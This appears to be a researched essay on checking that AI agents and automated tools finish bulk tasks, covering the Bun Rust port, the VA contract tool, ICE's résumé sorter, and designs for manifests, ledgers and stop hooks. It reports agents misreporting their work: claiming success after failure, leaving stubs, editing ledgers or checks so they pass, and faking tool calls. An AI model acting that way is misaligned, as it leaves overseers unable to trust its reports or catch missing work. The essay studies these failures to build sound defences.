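By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. One occurred because a line that added a file to a list sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so Bun failed for users even though it worked in the debug build. Tests run only on the debug build could not have found this bug, so a record of test results should include which build they ran on.

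In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. A comment beside the number marked it as a stand-in for a later phase of the work. Searching for such comments before the merge could have produced an exception list that included this number.

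In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) argues that the test suite was never good enough for this purpose. He asks why anyone should trust tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code to catch those in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley leads the Zig project and is openly hostile to Sumner, but his question is fair.

Sumner relied on the tests mainly to detect changes in behaviour, and on Rust's compiler to catch old kinds of memory bugs. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) points out that Rust reports many mistakes at compile time that Zig leaves to tests and reviews, though it adds that restructuring the Zig code might also have worked. The compiler's protection is incomplete because about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines are in "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer has to guarantee some of what the compiler normally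 checks.

"Unreviewed" is also too strong, since two agents reviewed each change and Sumner read much of the code himself. But the 19 faults support Kelley's narrower point that a program can pass this suite and still behave differently from the original. After the merge, Sumner's team also ran 11 rounds of security review with Anthropic's tools and began testing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, with automatically generated input. After 100 billion runs, the parser testing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

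There is some independent evidence that the port works in practice. Sumner reported that Claude Code had used it since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files. The file count needn't match the 1,448 original files, because a compiled program keeps only some of its source files' names. His findings confirm that Claude Code was using the Rust version, but it may not use every part of Bun.

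The total of 19 porting faults dates from six weeks before the stable release on 20 August, so users may have found more since. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues on 10 October, but that total does not show how many came from the port.

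## Every item processed, many wrong: two government screening tools

Sumner could check the Rust version of Bun for faults with more than a million comparisons. A tool that sorts contracts or job applicants has no such tests unless somebody writes them. In 2025 two US government bodies used AI tools for this, and both tools gave wrong answers that looked like ordinary ones.

### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

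The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and pays private companies for services such as blood tests and internet access. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the cost-cutting group DOGE (the Department of Government Efficiency) on 17 March and wrote a tool to review the VA's contracts the next day. It used an OpenAI model to identify contracts the VA could do without and labelled them "MUNCHABLE". In June 2025 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, which had obtained the code and results, reported that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

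It is unclear what share of the total that was. Lavingia spoke of 90,000 contracts and the VA's press secretary of 76,000, perhaps because they were using different dates or definitions. Neither figure shows how many contracts Lavingia put through the tool.

The tool sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, according to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts. That is roughly 1,700 to 2,000 words at five or six characters per English word, though ProPublica puts it at about 2,500. In a first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and in a second it decided whether the VA needed the contract. The opening pages of these contracts contain little more than summary information, so the model often had to judge a service without a full description of it.

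Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. In March 2025, OpenAI already had models that accepted over 50 times as much text. Today's models would probably misread fewer amounts. But the cut-off was in Lavingia's code, so a newer model in the same script would still receive only the first 10,000 characters.

The model gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it copied an irrelevant number from the page.

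The model's decisions about which contracts to keep were also poor. The prompt told it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but did not explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The model flagged several internet service contracts as too far removed from patients. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients safely. It had filled in every field for that contract as "not found", and flagged it on the assumption that it covered administrative support.

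#### How the VA and the developer responded

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said VA employees, including contracting experts, reviewed each contract several times before a decision to cancel it. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend acting directly on the tool's output. He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values and nobody cancelled a contract without human review.

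It is hard to judge how thorough that review was. Staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters, but both accounts date from before Lavingia's tool. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen of the flagged contracts among them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This overlap does not show that the tool caused the cancellations.

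The reporters had to work out for themselves which flagged contracts the VA had cancelled. They looked up the contracts on public contracting websites, then tried to speak to people who knew what the contracts were for, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. After the story appeared, two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, ProPublica reported.

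### Recruits with "officer" in their résumés

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. Recruits with police experience could take a four-week online course, and the others had to attend an eight-week course at a federal training centre in Georgia. In January 2026 NBC News, citing two unnamed officials, reported that an AI tool had put people without police experience on the online course.

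The tool treated applicants as experienced if the word "officer" appeared in their résumés, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, which relays the NBC report. A "compliance officer", who might check that a bank follows its own rules, therefore counted as police, as did an applicant who wrote that they hoped to become an ICE officer. A simple keyword search could make the same mistakes, and it is unclear whether the tool used a language model.

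ICE discovered the error in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring drive. The officials did not say what led to the discovery. ICE then had people review the résumés by hand and sent affected recruits to the training centre. The officials did not know how many of these recruits had gone out to make arrests before that, but said that field offices give new officers extra training, which those affected had probably received.

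The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, disputed that the error had done much harm. Its spokesperson told The Daily Beast (*ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*) that the error had affected about 200 of 12,000 hires, less than 2 per cent, and that nobody had started enforcement duties without appropriate training. The department has published no records that would let outsiders check either claim.

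The spokesperson expected more than 85 per cent of the new hires to be experienced officers, which leaves fewer than 1,800 who needed the full course. If the tool misclassified 200 of them, its error rate in that group was at least one in nine.

Experienced recruits also faced lighter background checks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so a wrong label may have affected those checks too. In July 2026 ICE lengthened its academy training and told past graduates to attend more, though this may have been unrelated to the sorting error.

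### What the basic checks would have reported

There is no public record of anyone running a count check or an identifier match on either tool, so what follows is analysis.

If Lavingia had listed the contract files before he started and the tool had returned one row per file, a count check and a match on file names would both have passed, despite 1,100 wrong values in the table.

Matching contract numbers against the input list might have worked slightly better, because the model extracted those numbers itself. The check would have flagged the ceiling-lift contract as missing and a row numbered "not found" as unexpected. But it would have caught this error only by luck, because relying on the model to supply identifiers is a bad design. The harness should generally attach them, as in the batch services, and this contract would then have passed the check too.

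For ICE, both checks would have shown that every applicant had a label. A count would also have made the hiring drive look finished. One official told NBC that ICE had met its target of 10,000 new officers on paper, but had not put that many on the street in 2025 because some needed retraining.

Even the proportions would have looked normal, because the tool classified most applicants as experienced and the department expected most of its hires to be experienced. A manager who looked only at the totals would have had no reason to check any résumés.

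### How much of each document reached the model

The harness can divide the number of characters it sends to the model by the number in the document. For a 100,000-character contract, the result for Lavingia's tool would have been 10 per cent. The harness could then wait to record a decision until it had sent the model the rest, in several requests if necessary. This check would have addressed the VA tool's most obvious fault, and it requires no knowledge of hospitals or contracts.

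A high share doesn't prove that the text was readable. Older contracts are often scans, and character-recognition software can misread them. *LLMs Take on Local Government Contracts*, a study of 21,629 agreements from Iowa, tested two such programs and measured character error rates of 8.7 and 20 per cent. If errors at the lower rate were spread evenly, a six-digit amount would be read correctly only about 58 per cent of the time. The errors probably cluster on the worst scans, so the harness should also flag pages that contain little recognisable text.

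The harness can also send the wrong document in full. An outdated version of a contract would then score 100 per cent. The ICE résumés probably would too, because they are short enough for a tool to process in full.

A summary is another kind of incomplete input. DOGE relied on summaries when it reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and education. Federal judge McMahon found in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) that DOGE's Justin Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He and his colleague did not read the applications. ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, counts 1,162 descriptions. A check against the descriptions would have shown full coverage even though almost nothing in the applications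 had been reviewed.

Even when the right text reaches a model, the model can misjudge it, as the agents in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews sometimes did.

### Rules for ranges, formats and repeated values

The warning sign was that 1,100 contracts had the same value, $34 million. Checking that each value fell within a plausible range would not have helped much, because a large hospital system can easily have a contract that size.

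Listing the most common values in each column would have put $34 million at the top. Adding up the column would also have signaled a problem, since those contracts alone total about $37 billion. Some repetition is legitimate, such as when many small contracts share a standard fee, so a person has to check a few of the contracts before rejecting the values. If the model had inflated each value by a different amount, the list would have shown nothing unusual.

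A format rule could send every record with a field marked "not found" to the exception list, and the harness could block any decision on those records. That would have caught the ceiling-lift contract. It would not have caught the internet contracts if the model had filled in their fields correctly, because the fault there was in the model's judgement.

For ICE, a rule could require every "experienced" label to include the name of a police agency, a job title and dates of employment, all copied from the résumé. The tool would find no such job on the résumé of an applicant who only hoped to become an officer. A bank's compliance officer might still pass if the tool entered the bank as the agency, unless the software also checked the employer against a list of police agencies. An applicant who invented a police career would pass both checks.

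### Comparison with an official database

The government publishes contract values on USASpending, a database of federal spending. If the database listed a contract at $35,000 and the tool gave $34 million, the harness could put the contract on the exception list without a person reading it. Better still, Lavingia could have taken the value from the database instead of from the model. Procurement experts made the same point to ProPublica, and one called the tool's method "the lazy approach".

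The comparison depends on the contract number. If the model misreads that too, the software may find no entry, or find a different contract with a plausible value. The harness therefore needs the number from the VA's own records. It also needs a definition of "value", because the money committed so far can be much less than the contract would cost if the VA took up every option. Two correct figures may therefore differ, and a rule that reports every difference could make the serious errors hard to find among the harmless differences.

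USASpending can't show whether a hospital needs its ceiling lifts, so the tool's decision has to go to someone who knows the hospital and has enough time to respond.

ICE's question, whether an applicant had worked as a police officer, was more factual. The agency could have checked each label against the records of the state boards that certify police officers, or asked the former employer. Neither source is complete. Someone who served in the military police might not appear in a state's records, so the agency should follow up on a missing match rather than reject the applicant.

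### Known-answer items mixed into the batch

A known-answer item is one that people have already judged, placed unmarked among the real items. When the batch is finished, the harness compares the tool's answers on these items with the correct ones. The planted defects in Smyth and colleagues' benchmark served a similar purpose.

VA contracting staff could have chosen 20 contracts that everyone agreed were essential and 20 that the department was going to drop anyway. The essential ones might have included ceiling lifts, internet service and the VA's contract procurement system, part of which the tool also flagged. If the tool had flagged six of the 20 essential contracts, Lavingia would have known that something was wrong with the instructions before he handed over his list.

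The test needs both wasteful contracts and sound ones, because a tool that flagged everything would get a perfect score on wasteful contracts alone. ProPublica found that the clarifications in the prompt that addressed past errors all concerned cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough.

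ICE would have been much more likely to catch the tool's errors by choosing which résumés to check than by sampling at random. If the department's figures are right, a random sample of 30 hires would have had about a 40 per cent chance of including someone the tool had misclassified, because most hires really were experienced. With 30 people known to have no police experience, the chance of catching at least one error rises to about 97 per cent. At a minute each, reviewers could choose and confirm 30 such résumés in about half an hour.

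The résumés would have to resemble the real ones, though. If the reviewers chose only résumés from cooks and teachers who never used the word "officer", the tool would pass. Known-answer items are good for finding faults that somebody has thought of, or that are common enough to turn up in any realistic set. Estimating the error rate for the whole batch still requires a random sample, because people choose known-answer items for their difficulty.

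The harness has to treat the known-answer items like real ones. If 10 of them are added to the 240 supplier contracts, the manifest should list 250, and the harness should remove the 10 before anyone uses the results. It should keep the answers where neither the agent nor the person adjusting the prompt can see them. Otherwise someone may keep changing the prompt until the agent gets those 10 right, while its performance on the other 240 stays the same or gets worse.

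People must also agree on the correct answers. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT or know how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. NEH staff had already rated the grants for their connection to DEI, and McMahon writes that Fox used ChatGPT on the ones staff had marked "not applicable". Every "Yes" therefore contradicted a staff rating. Someone testing the tool could have responded to these disagreements by examining the question or the ratings, but Fox used the answers to find more grants to terminate.

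## Who should run the check: the agent, the harness or the user

Somebody has to carry out each of these checks, and the agent, the harness and the user are good at different parts of the work. It divides into four duties:

1. Making the manifest, which includes deciding what the task covers.
2. Writing the ledger as the work goes on.
3. Comparing the manifest, the ledger and the output.
4. Resolving exceptions, by deciding whether to retry, exclude or accept each item that doesn't match.

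One party can have several duties. In Anthropic's feature-list project, the agent wrote the list, marked features as passing and looked for those not yet built. With a batch service, the user makes the manifest, the service keeps the ledger and the user's software compares the two.

| Duty | Agent | Harness | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the manifest | Can interpret a vague request, but may overlook items (Hadfield's audit) | Can export a whole list, but not judge whether it is the right one (the contract register) | Knows what the task was meant to cover, but may have no list |
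| Writing the ledger | Records its own claims (Anthropic's feature list) | Records events (Airbnb's status comments) | Too slow for more than a few dozen items |
| Comparing | May miss gaps | Exact and almost free | Reliable only for short lists |
| Resolving exceptions | Can repair an item at once, but may explain a problem away (Bun's stubs) | Can retry, but not judge | Can authorise an exclusion or check a bank statement (refund 312) |

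### How well agents notice what is missing

An agent can check its own work with little extra processing, because it already has the instructions and some of the items in its context. It can interpret oddities that a script would mishandle, such as two contracts saved in one file, and it can fix an error as soon as it finds one.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) gives an example of this. On one data task, the model Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 22 of 30 runs, but in 21 of those it first guessed a column name wrong ("age" instead of "AGE_YRS"). Its own error handling hid the mistake, which led to results such as an average age of 0.0. The model then read its output, recognised that the figure was impossible, looked up the real column names and corrected its code.

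The impossible average appeared in the output, where the model could detect it. Models are much worse at detecting a skipped contract, which leaves no trace in the output.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could identify lines missing from a text. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave the models both the full and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. Scores are F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and names few that are still there. The best average was 71.2 per cent, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, and no model scored above 40 per cent on the code changes. When the researchers inserted stray lines into the poems instead of removing any, the three models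 they tried scored nearly 99.5 per cent.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. If that holds for bulk tasks, an agent that has skipped 3 contracts out of 240 is less likely to notice than one that has skipped 60.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because they work by attending to particular pieces of their input, and a gap leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 per cent. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher. But as the researchers point out, a simple program could solve the whole benchmark, so there is little reason to give this comparison to any model.

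*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026) suggests that the weakness persists. When models reviewed lists of acceptable answers with two missing, they recovered the missing answers only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. They did, however, add about 1.1 wrong answers to each list that was already complete.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds the same problem in models that check AI-written clinical notes. A verification panel upheld 32.2 per cent of suspected wrong doses but only 6.1 per cent of suspected omissions. A judge can quote a wrong dose from the note but has nothing to quote when something was left out. The paper adds that placeholders can't help the judge, because anyone who knew where to put them would already know what was missing.

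When a bulk task has a manifest, though, the full list of inputs is known, so the harness can give the agent a table with one row per contract and an empty cell wherever a date is missing. An empty cell is much easier for the agent to notice than a contract that never came up. When the clinical-notes researchers let an automatic search rewrite the judge's prompt, the winning version also told the judge to list what should be there.

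### What a ledger did for search agents

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, measured the benefit of an explicit ledger, using questions instead of files. They chose 215 questions from five benchmarks. Each question sets at least three separate conditions for the answer. For example, a question might ask for a singer who was born in a certain city, won a certain prize and once worked as a teacher.

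Agents searched the web to answer questions with several conditions. For each run, an evaluator model then recorded whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent believed it was met. Ko and colleagues call an answer "underverified" if at least one condition lacks evidence or the evidence contradicts it. Even Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent, gave underverified answers to 52.1 per cent of the questions, and some of those answers were correct. A common fault was finishing without looking into one of the conditions, which is equivalent to skipping an item.

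In a second experiment, the agents received an updated ledger after every step. A separate model call filled it in from the search results. The table includes ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

| Agent | Correct answers, without → with ledger | Underverified answers, without → with ledger |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% → 41.4% | 62.8% → 57.7% |
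| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% → 50.7% | 76.3% → 49.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 51.4% |

The ledger helped one agent a great deal and hardly changed another. The researchers also made the larger ReAct agent search for longer without a ledger. It took about 27 more steps per question, and its underverified answers fell to 52.9 per cent, nearly as low as with the ledger. But its accuracy rose only to 41.3 per cent. Longer searching alone could therefore explain much of the fall in underverified answers with the ledger, but not the gain in accuracy.

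There is another reason to trust the accuracy figures more than the underverification figures. With the larger ReAct agent, the model that kept the ledger also decided which answers were underverified, so the agent was using notes written by the model that judged its verification. A different model judged whether the answers were correct.

A question with three or more conditions is a much smaller task than a job covering 240 contracts, but the arrangement would transfer easily because the agent only had to read the ledger, not write it.

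### Why a second model makes a weak auditor

A company could ask another model to read the transcript instead of asking the agent whether it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well this works. Its main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. For each run, a program checked whether the agent had left the database in the right state.

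The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 45 to 48 per cent of the failures on airline and retail jobs, the agent told the customer that it had succeeded. On telecoms jobs, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3 per cent. That is encouraging for independent checks, but Advani warns that one such set of jobs can't show that the customer's access caused the difference. The rate also varied by model, from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

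Five models then acted as judges. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the work was done, and the best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani had removed the agent's final message. Newer judges may do better, but a company that uses one should probably withhold the agent's final message from it.

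These judges could read about the database but could not query it. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a checking model tools to inspect the files and application data an agent had produced. In their example, a poor check of a budget workbook looks only at its labels and headers, while a better one reads the cells and recalculates the totals. The checker also records the requirements it couldn't settle, much as an exception list would.

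The full system passed 37.0 per cent of 600 office-automation tasks, compared with 34.3 per cent for a version without the active inspection. On a set of banking tasks, the figures were 49.5 and 46.0 per cent. These gains are modest, given that results varied by about two points from run to run. A different system with access to the benchmark's own scores passed 42.6 per cent of the office tasks, so there was room for better feedback than the checking model provided.

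An agent should still check its work before it reports, because it may repair something. Its verdict just shouldn't be what closes the job.

### A harness that refuses to end the run

A harness compares lists with ordinary code, which gives the same result every time, however confident the agent's report sounds. The harness can also act on that result. In Claude Code, for example, users can attach "hooks", which are scripts that run at set moments. A stop hook runs when the agent is about to finish, and if the script ends with exit code 2, Claude Code sends the agent back to work and gives it the script's error message as the reason.

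For the 240 contracts, the script could follow this outline:

```
when the agent tries to stop:
    manifest = read the list of 240 contracts     (agent cannot edit)
    ledger   = read the harness's own log         (agent cannot edit)
    results  = read the agent's table

    excluded   = contracts that a person has ruled out, with a reason
    missing    = manifest - results - excluded
    unexpected = results - manifest
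    repeated   = identifiers with more than one row in results
    unread     = contracts in results that the ledger
                 does not show as fully read

    if all four lists are empty:
        let the agent stop and record "check passed"
    else if this check has already blocked it three times:
        copy the four lists to the exception list
        let the agent stop and record "incomplete"
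    else:
        block the stop and send the four lists to the agent
```

Suppose the agent reports processing all 240 contracts, but its table has 233 rows. The hook blocks the agent and lists the seven missing contracts. The agent adds five of them but leaves out two whose files won't open. After the hook blocks it twice more, the run ends as "incomplete" with those two on the exception list.

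Without the limit of three, the damaged files would keep the agent running and adding to the bill until somebody noticed. Claude Code passes the script only a yes-or-no value for whether a stop hook has already sent the agent back, so the script has to keep its own count.

The agent also needs an honest way to finish when it finds no date in a contract. If the script required a date in every row, the agent could pass by inventing one. Sumner's agents wrote stubs under similar pressure. The table should therefore accept "no date found", which passes this check but goes to a person afterwards.

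#### What the harness cannot see

The comparison can only be as accurate as the log. If the agent uses a program to merge all the contracts into one file and then reads that file, the log may show one file opened instead of 240. The check would then list all 240 contracts as unread, even though the agent may have read every one. If the agent sends the contracts to an outside service, the log may show only that it sent them.

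The check also loses much of its value if the agent writes it. Suppose the agent assumes that all contracts are PDF files, but 12 of them are Word documents. It writes a script that lists the PDFs, processes them and compares the results with that same list. All the identifiers match, even though 12 contracts are missing. A person writing the script might make the same assumption, but if a colleague had drawn up the manifest, it would not necessarily contain the same mistake.

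An agent that can edit the ledger, or the hook itself, can make the check pass without doing the work. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when an agent tidying up a status file marks the last few unfinished rows as done. The hook's script therefore needs the same write protection as the manifest and the log. The harness should also log only the tools it actually ran, not those the model says it ran, because a transcript can contain faked tool calls.

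A stop hook doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent or the program crashes. The absence of an error message therefore doesn't show that the work passed the check, so the user should look for the words "check passed".

### What people notice

The user knows things that aren't in any file, such as whether "our suppliers" was meant to include the landlord. But few people have studied how well users catch an agent's omissions.

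In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and extracted 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 679 of these, the agent had misreported what it did, and in 301 it had stopped before the task was complete. One user later found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. We can't tell from these numbers how often agents fail in these ways, because nobody posts about a failure they never noticed.

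The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to each rate written scenarios covering five kinds of failure. Users mostly gave the highest seriousness ratings to the failures they expected to be hardest to notice, including false reports of completed actions (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Stopping early scored only 2.35 out of 5 for seriousness. That makes sense if users can see that the work is unfinished and tell the agent to continue, which they can't do when a report hides the gap.

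People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did. Experience may have taught them what to look for. Alternatively, people who had the failure but missed it may have counted themselves among those who had never had it.

After an agent misreported its work, participants mainly proposed checking its output by hand. Mittal and colleagues did not test whether these checks would find anything, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so the study shows how users expect to respond but little about how well they would do it.

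#### Surgical counts

Nurses count the sponges, needles and instruments before and after an operation because an object left inside the patient could kill them. In a 2003 study of 54 patients with objects left inside them, the surgeon Atul Gawande and colleagues found that staff had recorded the final count as correct in 88 per cent of the cases where they did one.

The study included only patients with a retained item, so it left out every case in which a count had led staff to find a sponge in time. Its figure of 88 per cent is therefore not the share of "correct" counts that are wrong. Natalia Egorova and colleagues got more complete data in 2008 from the records of 153,263 operations. Counting caught about 77 per cent of the retained items. Staff also dealt with 1,062 discrepancies in the counts, of which only 1.6 per cent, or about one in 60, involved an item inside a patient.

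A count can come out right with a sponge still in the patient if a pack of ten held eleven, or if somebody counted one sponge twice. The same kinds of error can leave a contract missing from a table with the expected 240 rows, and hospitals have tried the same remedy. In a randomised trial of 300 operations, also published in 2008, Caprice Greenberg and colleagues put a barcode on each sponge so that staff could match identifiers. The scanners found 32 discrepancies, and ordinary counting found 13. Counting took 5.3 minutes per operation with the scanners and 2.4 without them. The trial was far too small to show whether barcodes left fewer sponges in patients.

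Surgical staff count in pairs, follow a set procedure and know what is at stake. A user who compares two columns of 240 file names by eye has none of these advantages. Software should do the comparison and give the user the five or ten items that need a decision.

### Where the final comparison belongs

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a 1984 paper by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, addresses a similar question about networks. It considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The file can be damaged when the first computer reads it from disk, while it crosses the network, or when the second computer writes it. A network that checks every packet protects the file only while it crosses the network. To be sure the copy is correct, the program has to read the finished file back from the second disk and compare its checksum with the original's.

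"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which programmers trusted a network that checked data on each link. One of the computers between the links had a fault that occasionally swapped two bytes while it copied data in its own memory, where no link check applied. The fault gradually damaged the source code of an operating system, and the owners had to compare files with old printed listings by hand.

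Checks along the way are still useful under this argument. They find faults early and reduce the work of repeating the damaged part, as Uber's counts at each stage did for messages. But however many there are, they don't replace a comparison between the two ends.

For the contracts, one end is the set of agreements that bind the company, and the other is wherever the dates have to end up. If staff rely on calendar reminders, the final check should compare the manifest with the calendar entries, because comparing it only with the agent's table would miss a fault in the import. If the harness can't access the calendar, the user has to run this check or at least set it up.

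A company still needs to check a sample of the results to judge their content, because it has no planted defects like those of Smyth and colleagues to compare the results with.

#### Separating the duties

Accountants have long avoided giving one person control of a whole transaction. If the same employee approves payments, sends them and reconciles the bank account, that employee can make a mistake, or steal, without anyone else seeing a discrepancy. GAO's audit manual has a category of controls for this, called segregation of duties.

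An agent that makes the list, does the work and reports on it is in the same position as that employee. Moving even one of these duties elsewhere helps. Suppose somebody else makes the manifest, while the agent still does the work and keeps the ledger. A skipped contract will then stay hidden only if the ledger contains a false entry, and comparing the ledger with the output may expose that entry.

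Giving the duties to two agents separates them less than it seems to. Two copies of the same model may misread a request in the same way, and a checker that reads the first agent's confident summary may accept it, as Advani's judges tended to. A short script is more independent than a second agent because the first agent's claims don't affect its result. The people have to be separate too. An engineer who will miss a deadline if the check fails shouldn't be the only person who can override it.

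### The cost of extra checks

Every check takes time, and one that raises many false alarms can teach people to ignore it. Advani also built a simple detector based on telltale word patterns in transcripts. When set to flag a tenth of all runs, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, while the best judge model caught 13 per cent. But half of the flagged runs were fine. In 1,000 runs, a person would have to review 100 to find about 50 false successes, and the detector would miss about 19 more. That may be acceptable for refunds, but not for holiday photos.

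An identifier match raises false alarms too, for instance when a file has a new name or someone has excluded a contract without recording it. The user can settle these quickly because the check names the item to look at. Correcting the manifest also tends to stop them, whereas a detector that relies on wording will keep producing false alarms.

The harness should run the exact comparisons first and let the agent fix what it can, so that people see only what is left. Mittal and colleagues found that users didn't much mind unnecessary permission requests, rating them 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness. But those users were judging a single incident, and someone who gets 60 needless requests a day might well rate them as more serious.

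How much checking to do depends mainly on whether the company can undo a mistake. If it can, comparing after the work is enough, because someone can redo the missing items. Otherwise, the comparison has to come before the action. An agent that pays refunds should first produce the full list of proposed payments. The harness then compares that list with the manifest, and a person approves it before any money moves. Afterwards, somebody also has to compare the ledger with the payment system's records, as with refund 312.

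The choice also depends on the number of items. Reading both lists carefully may be faster than writing a script for 20 items, but a script is the only sensible option for 3,000 files, and the engineers' time is better spent on the failures.

The table applies this to three kinds of task. It is a reasoned but untested proposal, since none of the studies above compared different ways of dividing the four duties.

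| Duty | Low-stakes and reversible, such as tagging 300 photos | Large migration, such as converting 3,000 program files | Irreversible, such as paying 500 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the manifest | Harness, from a listing of the folder | Engineers, from a fixed version of the code, with a list of the existing tests | User, from the order records. A colleague confirms the total by a second route |
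| Writing the ledger | Agent, in a progress file | Harness, from its own logs and the test results | Harness, before and after each payment. The agent can't edit it |
| Comparing | Harness, once, when the agent tries to stop | Harness after every stage. Engineers compare the final code with the manifest | Harness before any payment. Afterwards, somebody who didn't run the job compares the ledger with the payment system's records |
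| Resolving exceptions | Agent retries once. The user sees what is left and may ignore it | Agent repairs failures. Engineers approve every exclusion and every change to an existing test | User decides each case. The agent may gather information but can't retry a payment |
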